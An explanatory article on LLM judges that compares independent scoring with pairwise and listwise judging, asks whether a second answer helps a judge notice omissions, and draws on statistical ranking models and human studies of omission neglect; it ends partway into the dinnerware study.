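# Comparative and independent scoring by LLM judges: does seeing a second answer reveal what the first left out?

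## How LLM judges score answers, alone or side by side

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, prompted or trained to assess the output of another system, usually another language model. People began using LLM judges because many tasks given to language models have no single correct answer. A good summary, memo or travel blog post can be worded in many ways. Older programs, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, measure this kind of quality badly, and human readers are slow and expensive.

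*LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes LLM judging as a function. Its inputs are the mode of evaluation (one answer, a pair or a list), the criteria, the answers and, optionally, a reference. It can return a result, such as a score or a ranking, along with an explanation of that result and feedback on how to improve the answer. Whoever sets up the judge decides which of these outputs to ask for, and some judges return only a number.

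Artificial Analysis ranks AI models with *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, a public benchmark of simulated office work. Judges mark each piece of work pass or fail on a list of checks. They also compare it with another model's work on the same task and say which has the better analysis and which looks more professional.

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) examines best-of-n selection, in which a system drafts several answers to one prompt and delivers the one the judge rates highest. Judges can also be used in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever earned a high reward, and a judge can supply that reward when no program can check the answer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They relied mainly on judges that scored each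 answer from 0 to 9, because comparing pairs takes far more computation during training.

Companies also run LLM judges on systems in daily use. The judge receives one output at a time, such as a medical note that an AI scribe has drafted from a consultation, and has to pass or flag it without another to compare it with.

### The methods on one example

Take a made-up case. A landlord sends round a notice: the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12 while a plumber replaces a pipe; afterwards, top-floor tenants should run their taps for five minutes before drinking; the caretaker will put a sign in the hall. A tenant on the top floor asks an assistant for a short summary. Here are three candidate answers:

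- Answer A: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12."
- Answer B: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Afterwards, run your taps for five minutes before drinking."
- Answer C: "The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 3. Afterwards, run your taps for five minutes before drinking."

The notice is the source, the material an answer should respect or cover. In every row of the table, the judge also has the notice and the tenant's request. The verdicts are invented examples of the form a verdict takes.

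| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|
| Independent scoring | A; then B in a separate prompt | "7"; then "8" |
| Pairwise ranking | A and B together | "B is better" |
| Pairwise scoring | A and B together | "A: 5, B: 8" |
| Listwise judging | A, B and C together | "B, A, C" |
| Scoring against a reference answer | A and an approved summary | "5" |
| Scoring against a rubric | A and a list of criteria | "Hours: met. Taps: not met." |

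Independent scoring is also called pointwise or absolute scoring. A language model assigns a probability to every score it might write, and Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish two ways to get a verdict from those probabilities. One takes the most likely score, and the other averages all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the first method gives 7 and the second gives 7.4. Two answers that tie under the first method can get different scores under the second.

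Comparative judging methods put two or more answers in the same prompt. In pairwise ranking, the judge may choose between two verdicts, three if ties are allowed, or five grades from "much better" to "much worse". Judges can favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias, so Wang and colleagues run each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. In pairwise scoring, the judge gives each answer a number, but the second score isn't independent of the first because the first is already in the judge's context.

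Judging *n* answers independently takes *n* prompts, while judging every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. For seven answers, that is 7 prompts for independent judging and 42 for judging every pair in both orders. Listwise judging puts all the answers in one prompt. The judge may compare every pair before writing the ranking, write the ranking directly, or name only the best answer.

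A reference answer is an answer that somebody treats as correct or good and shows to the judge as a standard. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes it as a target for correctness and coverage, among other things. Using a reference makes the distinction between scoring alone and scoring side by side less clear, because the judge grades one answer but has a second text to contrast with it. A comparator is any text that the judge can contrast with the answer it is grading, whether a competing answer or a reference answer.

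A rubric is a written list of criteria, and it can direct the judge to a missing item without supplying a whole second answer. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is a good picture of how the scoring works. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lays it out, each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and a program computes

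score = (points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of the positive points available),

cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the landlord's rubric gives 5 points for the right day and hours, 8 for the advice about the taps, and −6 for stating wrong hours. Answer A gets 5/13, or 0.38. Answer B gets 1. Answer C loses the first 5 points and pays the penalty, which leaves 2/13, or 0.15.

Li and colleagues warn against relying on conversions between independent scores and pairwise verdicts, such as ranking answers by their separate scores. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4 when it scores them separately, yet not choose the first when it compares them side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

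*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed pairwise comparison, single-answer grading and reference-guided grading for LLM judges. It also introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. In 2024, the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard used LLM judges instead of people to choose the better of two replies. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) calls pairwise comparison central to the evaluation of generative models, together with methods like Elo, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a rating.

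### Omission, commission and brevity

Answer C changes the hours, which is a commission, an error in what the answer says. Answer A leaves out the taps, which is an omission, relevant information that the answer should contain but doesn't. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In their test notes, a commission adds or alters a fact, and an omission removes one.

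Under that definition, a fact from the source that is missing from an answer is an omission only if the answer should contain it. None of the three answers mentions the sign in the hall, for example, and no sensible reader would mark them down for it. Fox and colleagues acknowledge this in their own field, where a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the consultation.

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, offer the cleanest way to tell the two apart. They ask two separate questions about every sentence of a patient's record. Is it salient, meaning does it belong in the summary? And is it covered, meaning does its content appear there? An omission is a sentence that is salient and not covered. They define salience as the probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content, given the whole record, and they estimate it from summaries that clinicians wrote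 in the past. Coverage has three grades: absent, indirectly reflected and directly stated. Their candidate omissions are then

{the *K* most salient sentences} ∩ {sentences with coverage "absent"}.

On this account, the line between omission and brevity is partly a choice, because someone has to pick *K*. A larger *K* catches more omissions but also includes more sentences that a good writer would have left out.

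Whether an omission matters also depends on the reader. For a tenant on the ground floor, leaving out the taps would be fine. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a scoring guide for summaries of medical records, takes the reader into account. If a specialist recommends that the family doctor order a bone-density scan, a summary for that doctor must mention it, because the doctor has to act. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the same omission is only "potentially pertinent", because the scan is useful to know about but requires no action from the doctor right now.

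Whether an omission is reasonable also depends on the length of the answer. Under the annotation guidelines in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), annotators rate content on four levels, from what they would leave out to what they would definitely include. One middle level is for content they would include if there were room. Omitting such content is reasonable in a two-line summary but more doubtful in a full page.

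This complicates any test of whether comparison helps a judge notice omissions. A longer answer nearly always contains something that a shorter one lacks, so a judge that marks the shorter answer down for every such difference is penalising brevity rather than detecting omissions. On a badly built test, both behaviours would produce the same result.

### Four meanings of "more informative"

People who call comparative verdicts more informative than scores can mean at least four different things, each with its own measure.

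They may mean that the method separates answers that differ. A judge that gives both A and B a 7 has not separated them. For single pairs, the measure is the tie rate, the share of answer pairs that a method fails to separate. For a whole benchmark, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two systems' average scores that can be distinguished from noise. It is about 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the error variance of a system's average. If it is half a point, the benchmark cannot show whether a model scoring 7.4 is better than one scoring 7.2.

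A judge can also be measured by its agreement with a trusted standard, since separating two answers is of little use if the judge ranks the wrong one higher. Wang and colleagues give a judge one point for picking the answer that human raters preferred, half a point for a tie and nothing for picking the other answer. Fox and colleagues apply the same scoring to planted errors, counting how often the judge scores a flawed copy of a note below the intact original, with ties as half. On this measure, called paired discrimination, random guessing earns 0.5. The choice of standard matters because the answer people prefer may not be the correct one. Remeli and Hardt instead check rankings of models against the models' accuracy on questions with known answers.

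A verdict would also be informative if it gave the reason for the difference between two answers, but neither "B is better" nor a score of 7 does. *PersEvalBench* (2026) encounters this problem. It tests whether LLM judges can tell when a reply makes appropriate use of what is known about a user. A reply can use too little of the user's history or too much, and a developer can't tell which from a score or a pairwise choice. To find out, the developer needs the judge to explain its verdict or answer a more specific question.

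Finally, a judge may need to decide whether an answer is good enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise ranking with collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring with work such as grading students, which needs an absolute judgment on a stable scale. A hospital with only one note to assess also needs an absolute judgment, so Fox and colleagues measure single notes differently from pairs. They compare how often the judge flags flawed notes with how often it flags clean ones.

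A method can gain on one of these and lose on another. A judge that must choose between A and B has a tie rate of zero, even if it chooses at random. It will also pick a winner from two bad summaries, which doesn't help the tenant decide whether to rely on either. Landesberg gives an example where ties are the problem. Four candidate answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives all four the same top score. The system then picks one at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 when 0.90 was available. The same judge could still agree well with the standard across a whole dataset, because it can tell prompts that draw good answers from prompts that draw poor ones.

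### The two claims

The case for comparative judging rests on two claims that people often run together.

One possible advantage of side-by-side judging is that it exposes omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out that someone can check an invented fact because it appears in the answer, while an omitted fact leaves no text to check. A second answer that contains the missing fact would supply that text. In *SCAN*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) give a more general version of this argument to explain why pairwise judging works. They say that a judge with two responses finds the differences, decides which response is better on each, and picks the overall winner based on the differences that matter most, while a judge with one response struggles to find those differences.

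The other claim is that comparison yields more informative judgments, whatever kind of flaw is being judged. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) makes a version of this claim about training judges, holding that the pairwise format carries a signal that the pointwise format lacks. The general claim could be true even if the claim about omissions is false, because comparison might help a judge notice clumsy prose or wrong dates but not missing facts.

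A judge can rank two answers correctly without noticing what the worse one leaves out. Suppose it sees A and B together and correctly picks B. It may have picked B because B is longer, since judges can favour length, and not noticed that A leaves out the taps. A judge that calls A incomplete, but doesn't say the same of a complete answer, gives better evidence that it noticed the omission. Even then, it may not be able to name what is missing, and the tenant needs to be told about the taps.

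## The theoretical case for comparison and its limits

The claim that a second answer exposes omissions rests on a short chain of steps:

1. A missing fact leaves no text in the answer for the judge to point at.
2. A comparator may contain the fact.
3. The judge then has a concrete statement to check.
4. By checking it, the judge finds the gap.

Any of these steps can fail. The claim that comparisons are more informative in general has a different, statistical basis.

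### Why a missing fact is hard to find

Fox and colleagues suspect that judges do badly with the open question "is anything missing?" because it gives them nothing to check. They cite work suggesting that the attention mechanism in language models handles missing content poorly.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea for answer keys written by language models. Let S\* be the set of items that belong in the key, and Ŝ the set that the model wrote. A reviewer can find a wrongly included item (in Ŝ but not in S\*) by checking whether each written item belongs. To find an omission (in S\* but not in Ŝ), the reviewer has to think of an item that the model didn't write down, which is the same work as writing the key. Chen and colleagues call omissions "witness-poor".

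Their experiments suggest why a comparator might help. They gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models did better when they judged one word at a time than when they listed all the words that fit the rule. F1 scores, which combine completeness and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.60 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest when judging, and from 0.26 to 0.48 when listing. A comparator turns the harder task into the easier one by giving the judge a candidate, so the judge only has to decide whether it belongs.

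That advantage shrinks when a short rule determines what belongs. On such tasks, Chen and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering cut the gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. A judge that can write its own list doesn't need a second answer for comparison. But no short rule determines what belongs in a good summary of the landlord's notice.

A judge can also sometimes detect an omission from the text that remains. In the complete medical notes that Fox and colleagues started with, 32% of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. A note can therefore omit an examination finding but still refer to it in the conclusion. In principle, a careful judge could notice this mismatch without seeing a second note, but both detectors that Fox and colleagues recommend missed omissions when the missing fact was fully restated elsewhere.

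### Whether the comparator contains the fact

Suppose each answer contains a given required fact with probability *p*, and answer A has left it out. If the omissions in different answers are independent, one comparator contains the fact with probability *p*. With *k* comparators, the chance that at least one contains it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For *p* = 0.7, that is 0.70 with one comparator and 0.973 with three.

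Answers to the same question are rarely independent, though. A fact that one writer overlooks, perhaps because it sits in an awkward part of the source, is one that another writer may overlook too. Let *r* be the correlation between the two answers' inclusion of the fact. Then

P(both contain it) = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

P(B contains it and A doesn't) = *p* − *p*² − *rp*(1 − *p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

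Dividing the probability that only B contains the fact by 1 − *p*, the probability that A lacks it, gives *p*(1 − *r*). This is the chance that B reveals the omission when A has left the fact out. With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.6, it is 0.28.

The judge still has to detect the difference. The last column of the table uses a detection rate of 60%, chosen only for illustration.

| Comparators (*p* = 0.7) | Chance that one contains the missing fact | Chance that the judge also notices |
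|---|---|---|
| One, independent | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Three, independent | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| One, *r* = 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| One, *r* = 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The figure for three comparators is probably generous, since a judge with more text to read may notice less of it.

There is good evidence that language models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, while random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

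These studies measured wrong answers and bad forecasts, not omissions, so their numbers aren't estimates of *r*. If omissions behaved like forecasting errors, with a correlation of 0.77, a comparator would have a 0.16 chance of exposing an omission.

Using a better model to write the comparator may not solve this. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Suppose better models raise *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 and *r* from 0.6 to 0.8. The first answer then has fewer omissions, but a comparator exposes only 18% of them, down from 28%.

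Adding comparators helps less when the answers tend to omit the same facts. Suppose that, with probability *r*, the answers either all include a given fact or all omit it, and that otherwise each answer includes or omits it independently. The correlation between any two answers is then *r*, and *k* comparators expose an omission with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*). For *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.6, this probability is 0.39 with three comparators, and adding more cannot raise it above 0.40.

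In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, an applicant whom every firm rejected is like a fact that every answer leaves out. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.75^20, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, around 20% got none.

Even when a comparator contains the fact, the judge has to recognise that the fact belongs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a sense of how often a judge might fail to do so. At least one of 15 models chose the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they could outvote the models that were right. If only one comparator in three mentions the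 taps, a judge that goes by the majority will treat the taps as a stray detail.

The judge can also have the same blind spot as the models it scores. Kim and colleagues found that LLM judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

### What the judge can do with the extra text

If the judge already has the source, the comparator adds nothing to what the judge could learn about it. The advice about the taps is in the landlord's notice whether or not answer B repeats it. Under the data-processing inequality in information theory, a text derived from a source cannot contain more information about the source than the source does. The comparator can still direct the judge's attention to the taps over everything else in the notice. It also shows that another writer thought the taps worth mentioning,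 though a single writer's choice is only weak evidence of salience.

When a judge can't see the source, a second answer can supply evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't settle the cost, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer. Kumar and colleagues argue that even a highly capable judge can't recover a distinction that its input doesn't contain. A second answer that quoted the price range would have added the distinction to the input, but the judge couldn't have told whether that answer's range was read from a source or invented.

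This matters because a comparator's extra material may be padding or simply false. Suppose a good answer should contain ten facts, with *p* = 0.7 again. Answer A lacks three of them on average, and an independent comparator contains 2.1 of those three. If the comparator also makes two statements that A lacks and that don't belong in a good answer, a judge that treated every addition as an omission by A would be right about half the time (2.1 out of 4.1). With *r* = 0.6, the comparator contains only 0.84 of the missing facts, and the judge would be right about 30% of the time. On average, more than two of A's three omissions would remain hidden.

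A comparator can draw a judge's attention to the wrong things even when the judge has the source and the comparator is correct. When Kumar and colleagues gave judges the news article behind a summary, a larger share of the errors the judges reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary beside the article removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. This difference makes sense, since an article has many acceptable summaries and departing from one of them often isn't a fault. The test used errors that human annotators had marked in the text, so it doesn't measure how a reference affects the search for omissions.

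Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, report a more favourable result. Their judge chooses between two candidate answers. The system first generates more answers to the same prompt, compares each candidate with each of them, and keeps the written comparisons in which the candidate lost. The judge reads these criticisms before choosing. In one example, the candidates were rewrites of a sentence about someone who had studied for hours without finishing a task. Comparison with another rewrite showed that one candidate had dropped the word "he", so that the task seemed to have done the studying.

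With GPT-4o as the judge, adding comparisons with extra answers raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 73.6% to 80.3%. A majority vote over 16 ordinary judgments reached 76.7%, so the gain didn't come only from giving the judge more attempts. Some of it came from selecting the critical comparisons, since selecting comparisons at random reached 78.6%. These results support the idea that extra answers direct a judge's attention to details it would otherwise miss. But the ordinary judge already saw both candidates together, and the benchmarks measure correct choices rather than omissions found.

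### Scores, comparisons and noise

The statistical case for comparison starts from a model that Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, published in 1927. Each item has a quality *w*. Someone who compares items *i* and *j* perceives the difference in their qualities plus some random noise, and picks whichever seems better. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *c*, then

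P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)/*c*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a logistic curve instead:

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)/*c*)).

Both models depend only on differences in quality between answers. Adding 10 to every answer's quality does not change any of the probabilities, so comparing a set of answers cannot show whether any of them is good enough.

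Both models also assume that all the verdicts reflect a single scale of quality. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds multiply (7/3 × 7/3), and A must beat C about 84% of the time. But Qian, Sun and colleagues, in *Who can we trust?*, found that LLM judges' comparison probabilities were often inconsistent. They added a parameter to the Bradley–Terry model for how well each judge discriminates, and estimated it from the comparisons alone. On standard benchmarks, this model produced better rankings than averaging the judges did.

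Now suppose a judge scores two answers separately. Let *d* be the true difference in quality, and let each score have independent noise with standard deviation *s*. Variances add, so the difference between the scores has noise *s*√2. The chance of ordering the pair correctly is

Φ(*d*/(*s*√2)) with two separate scores, and

Φ(*d*/*c*) with one direct comparison.

Comparison is therefore better when *c* < *s*√2. With *d* = 0.5, *s* = 1 and *c* = 0.7, separate scores order the pair correctly about 64% of the time and a direct comparison about 76%. With *c* = 1, a comparison is as noisy as a single score but is still correct 69% of the time, because the noise enters once instead of twice.

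*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one of neutral quality. On this view, scoring two answers involves comparing each with an imaginary item, while comparing them directly takes only one comparison and no imaginary item.

Another argument for comparison is that it cancels out the difficulty of the question, but subtracting separate scores does this too. If a hard question lowers both scores by 2, the difference between them stays the same. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) uses this to build comparisons by subtracting two separate scores that a judge gave on the same prompt.

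So *s* should include only the noise that differs between the two scores. If three quarters of the variance in a judge's scores comes from the question, the noise in the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.71, and separate scores order the pair correctly 76% of the time, the same as direct comparison. Averaging four independent scores of each answer would have the same effect, though repeated scores from one judge are unlikely to be fully independent.

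The two claims for comparison involve different terms in the formulas. The general claim is that comparing lowers the noise, *c*. But if the judge doesn't notice that a fact is missing, the difference it perceives, *d*, is zero, and Φ(0) is 0.5 however low the noise is. Comparison can help with such an omission only if it raises *d* by making the judge notice it.

### When comparing beats scoring

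Comparing two things may be less noisy than scoring them if people don't compare by scoring each one and subtracting. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) points out that a simple argument for scores assumes they do. That argument is that comparisons can never be better than scores, because scores can be turned into a ranking and so must contain at least as much information.

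The team tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 workers either to give numbers, such as the area of a circle or the distance between two cities, or to pick the larger of two such quantities. They then turned the numbers into rankings and counted the errors.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015), a longer treatment, reports that comparison had a lower error than scoring on six of seven tasks. The error was 6% for comparison and 17% for scoring on the circles, 20% and 29% on the pitch of piano notes, and 40% and 42% on counting spelling mistakes. Scoring did slightly better on advertising taglines, where the measure was disagreement between workers. Comparing was faster on every task. The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction.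 For the distances between cities, the 2014 paper reports an error of 46% for scoring, while the 2015 paper reports 20%.

Both papers also cover how well each method recovers the actual qualities when many measurements are combined. With *N* items and *M* scores, the average squared error per item is *Ns*²/*M*. With *M* comparisons under Thurstone's model, it is *Nc*²/*M* times a factor that depends on how widely the qualities are spread relative to the noise. Both errors are proportional to *N*/*M*, so the choice between the methods depends on the noise and the spread, not on the number of items or measurements.

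This doesn't give a practical threshold, because the proofs only place the factor within very wide bounds. With the constants in the 2014 paper, comparison is guaranteed to do better only if *s* is at least about nine times *c*. Shah and colleagues advise measuring the noise of both methods on a few items with known answers.

The better method can also depend on the goal. When the researchers combined the judgments of five workers at a time, scores recovered the number of spelling mistakes about as accurately as comparisons did (squared error was 0.350 for scores and 0.358 for comparisons), but comparisons recovered the order better on all three tasks analysed this way.

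The error also depends on which pairs are compared. In the 2015 analysis, it grows at the same rate whether every item is compared with one common item or all pairs are compared. It grows faster when each item is compared only with its neighbours in a chain.

One of the same researchers later co-wrote a defence of scores. Many people who work with ratings believe that, when reviewers use the scale in different and unknown ways, only the order of each reviewer's scores means anything. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that this is wrong. In their simplest case, two reviewers each read one of two papers, assigned at random. Neither reviewer has compared anything, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess. Wang and Shah's method picks the paper with the higher score with probability

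(1 + *w*(gap))/2,

where *w* is a function that rises with the gap between the two scores, such as gap/(1 + gap).

Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.6, while a harsh reviewer would give them 0.2 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the method is right 72% of the time. If the harsh reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.2 and 0.6, and the method is right 36% of the time. The average is 54%, which is better than guessing. The method works because the gap between the scores is always wider when the higher score belongs to the better paper.

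The advantage is small here, and Wang and Shah limit their claim to careful reviewers, whose scores agree with the rankings they would give. They exclude quick online tasks, where scores and rankings may conflict, so their result is compatible with the Mechanical Turk experiments. Fageot and colleagues review the debate and find that most published work favours comparisons; the only opposing work they know of is Wang and Shah's. In their own simulations, a mixture of ratings and comparisons beats either alone on the same budget when the order of the best items matters most and the comparisons concentrate on those items.

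### Coarse scores and ties

A score can also fail to separate two answers because the scale is too coarse. Suppose a judge perceives quality perfectly but can give only whole numbers, and two answers differ by 0.5. Rounding gives them the same score half the time, depending on where they fall on the scale. If ties count as half, the judge scores 0.75 on average on such pairs, even though it could have ordered every one correctly. In general, if the steps on the scale have size *h* and the difference *d* is smaller than *h*, the chance of a tie is 1 − *d*/*h*.

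Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how many raters are needed to rank items from coarse ratings. In their model, each rater has a personal threshold and approves every item above it. A rater can separate two items only if the threshold falls between them. The first rater therefore sorts the items into two bins, and later raters split the bins further, but items in the same bin stay tied. Ranking *n* items almost perfectly takes a number of raters that grows as *n*², while sorting by direct comparison takes about *n* log *n* comparisons. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 raters against roughly 660 comparisons. The model assumes noiseless ratings and comparisons, so the whole difference comes from the coarse scale and the unknown thresholds.

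When raters have different thresholds, adding more of them can gradually break ties. A single LLM judge varies less, so asking it again may produce the same tie. One way to get a finer scale from the same judge is to average all possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Wang and colleagues do.

Ties become more common when a judge uses only part of its scale. Sood examined 480 answers that GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, had scored on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gave 61% of them exactly 0.85. At that rate, at least 37% of randomly chosen pairs will tie (0.61 × 0.61).

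Sood concludes that the judge is more useful for ordering answers than for measuring them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the headline figure of 85% suggests. The judge gave the two answers different scores in 26 of 49 same-prompt pairs, and ordered 22 of those 26 correctly, which gives the 85%. However, 18 of the 26 pairs compared a normal answer with one from a system labelled "unhelpful". The judge ordered all 18 of these correctly, and only four of the other eight.

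### What a verdict leaves out

Forcing a choice removes ties, but the verdict "B is better" doesn't show by how much. B may have won because of a comma or because it included a warning that A left out. In Sood's view, this loss matters only if the judge could reliably measure the size of the difference. If the gap between scores of 0.81 and 0.86 is mostly noise, dropping it loses little information.

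When the sizes are real, the loss can be serious. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a model that has to settle on one strategy for several questions. Here is their example with numbers filled in:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
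| Total | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

C has the highest total. But A beats C on two of the three questions and B on two of the three, so a method that counts wins chooses A. More verdicts don't help if they are free of noise, because they only repeat the same order.

Zhao and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. For any pretrained model and any way of training it only on comparisons, the result falls short of the best available for some goals, by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of strategies. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method using only comparisons can always find the most preferred model, because comparisons don't show how to weigh a loss on one question against a gain on another.

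When a judge's comparisons are noisy, repeating them can reveal some of what a single verdict leaves out, namely how far apart the two answers are. Under Thurstone's model, an answer that wins 76% of the time is ahead by about 0.7 standard deviations of the noise in the score difference, but one that wins every time could be ahead by any amount. However, Zhao and colleagues show that their limit still holds under one form of Bradley–Terry noise.

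These results concern the choice of one system or strategy for many questions. Picking the better of two answers to a single question requires only their order. This distinction matters for omissions because a serious one may occur on only a few questions. Suppose two assistants each summarise three of the landlord's notices. The first writes slightly better summaries of two notices but leaves out the advice about the taps from the third. The second leaves out nothing. Counting pairwise wins favours the first assistant by two to one. Adding up scores of 8, 8 and 2 for the first and 7, 7 and 8 for the second would favour the second, but the judge would give such scores only if it detected the missing advice and took off enough points.

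## What studies of human judgment show

People overlook missing information too. They form firm opinions from a partial description without allowing for what it leaves out. Psychologists call this omission neglect and have studied it mostly in consumers judging products.

### Judging a car from a partial description

*Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) builds on an earlier study of cameras. People who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras liked a camera equally well, and were equally confident, whether they had read a few good things about it or many. They became more cautious only when something made them aware that important information was missing.

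The 2003 experiments suggest a reason: people base their view of what matters on what the description mentions. In the first, 171 students read four comments about a touring bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its gears and brakes, warranty, weight and ride. The researchers then took the description away and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they hadn't. The gap was widest among those who knew least about bicycles. Among the 18 who knew a lot, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

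The second experiment added another car for comparison. All 83 students read about car A, whose description gave its price and three good features. Of these, 46 read only about car A, while the other 37 also read about car B, which was in the same price range and had six good features that A's description didn't mention.

| Average response | Car A alone | Car A beside car B |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of A (−4 to +4) | 1.29 | 0.66 |
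| Features named as important, of the 3 in A's description | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| Features named as important, of the 6 missing from it | 1.76 | 2.62 |
| Was the information about A sufficient? (0 to 9) | 3.31 | 2.73 |

Seeing B made students rate A lower and made them more likely to name the features that A's description lacked. When Sanbonmatsu and colleagues controlled for which features students thought important, the effect of B on the rating was no longer significant. They conclude that seeing B lowered the rating by changing what students looked for.

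This is the closest human parallel to the claim that a second answer exposes omissions, and it supports only part of that claim. The researchers acknowledge that a very attractive B could also lower A's rating by contrast. Students who had just read about B's repair record might also list reliability because it was fresh in their minds, without noticing that A's description never mentioned it. Nobody asked them what was missing from A. The closest question was whether they had enough information about A, and the difference there wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also wrote B's description to contain exactly what A's lacked, and two real answers to the same question will rarely complement each other so neatly.

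Students also gave more weight to missing information when a list named the features left out. In the third experiment, 98 business students read about car A and then divided 100% of importance among a list of features and a final category for "all other attributes". When the list had only the three features in the description, students gave those three 80.8% of the weight. When it had nine, the same three got 34.7%, the average rating of the car fell from 1.65 to 0.31, and students found the information less sufficient (3.12 against 3.90). The list is a simple rubric, and it lowered the rating by about twice as much as the second car had, though the two experiments used different students and tasks.

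Memory for pictures shows a related asymmetry. People who see a drawing and later see an altered version detect an added detail much more easily than a deleted one. Swapping the order of the drawings turns an addition into a deletion, so someone can see both versions and still miss what one leaves out. An LLM judge might likewise notice an omission more easily if it reads the incomplete answer first. The effect could be weaker when both answers stay in view, since the judge doesn't have to remember the first.

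### The dinnerware study

*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes joint evaluation, in which people compare several options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see each option alone. These are the human counterparts of comparative judging and independent scoring.

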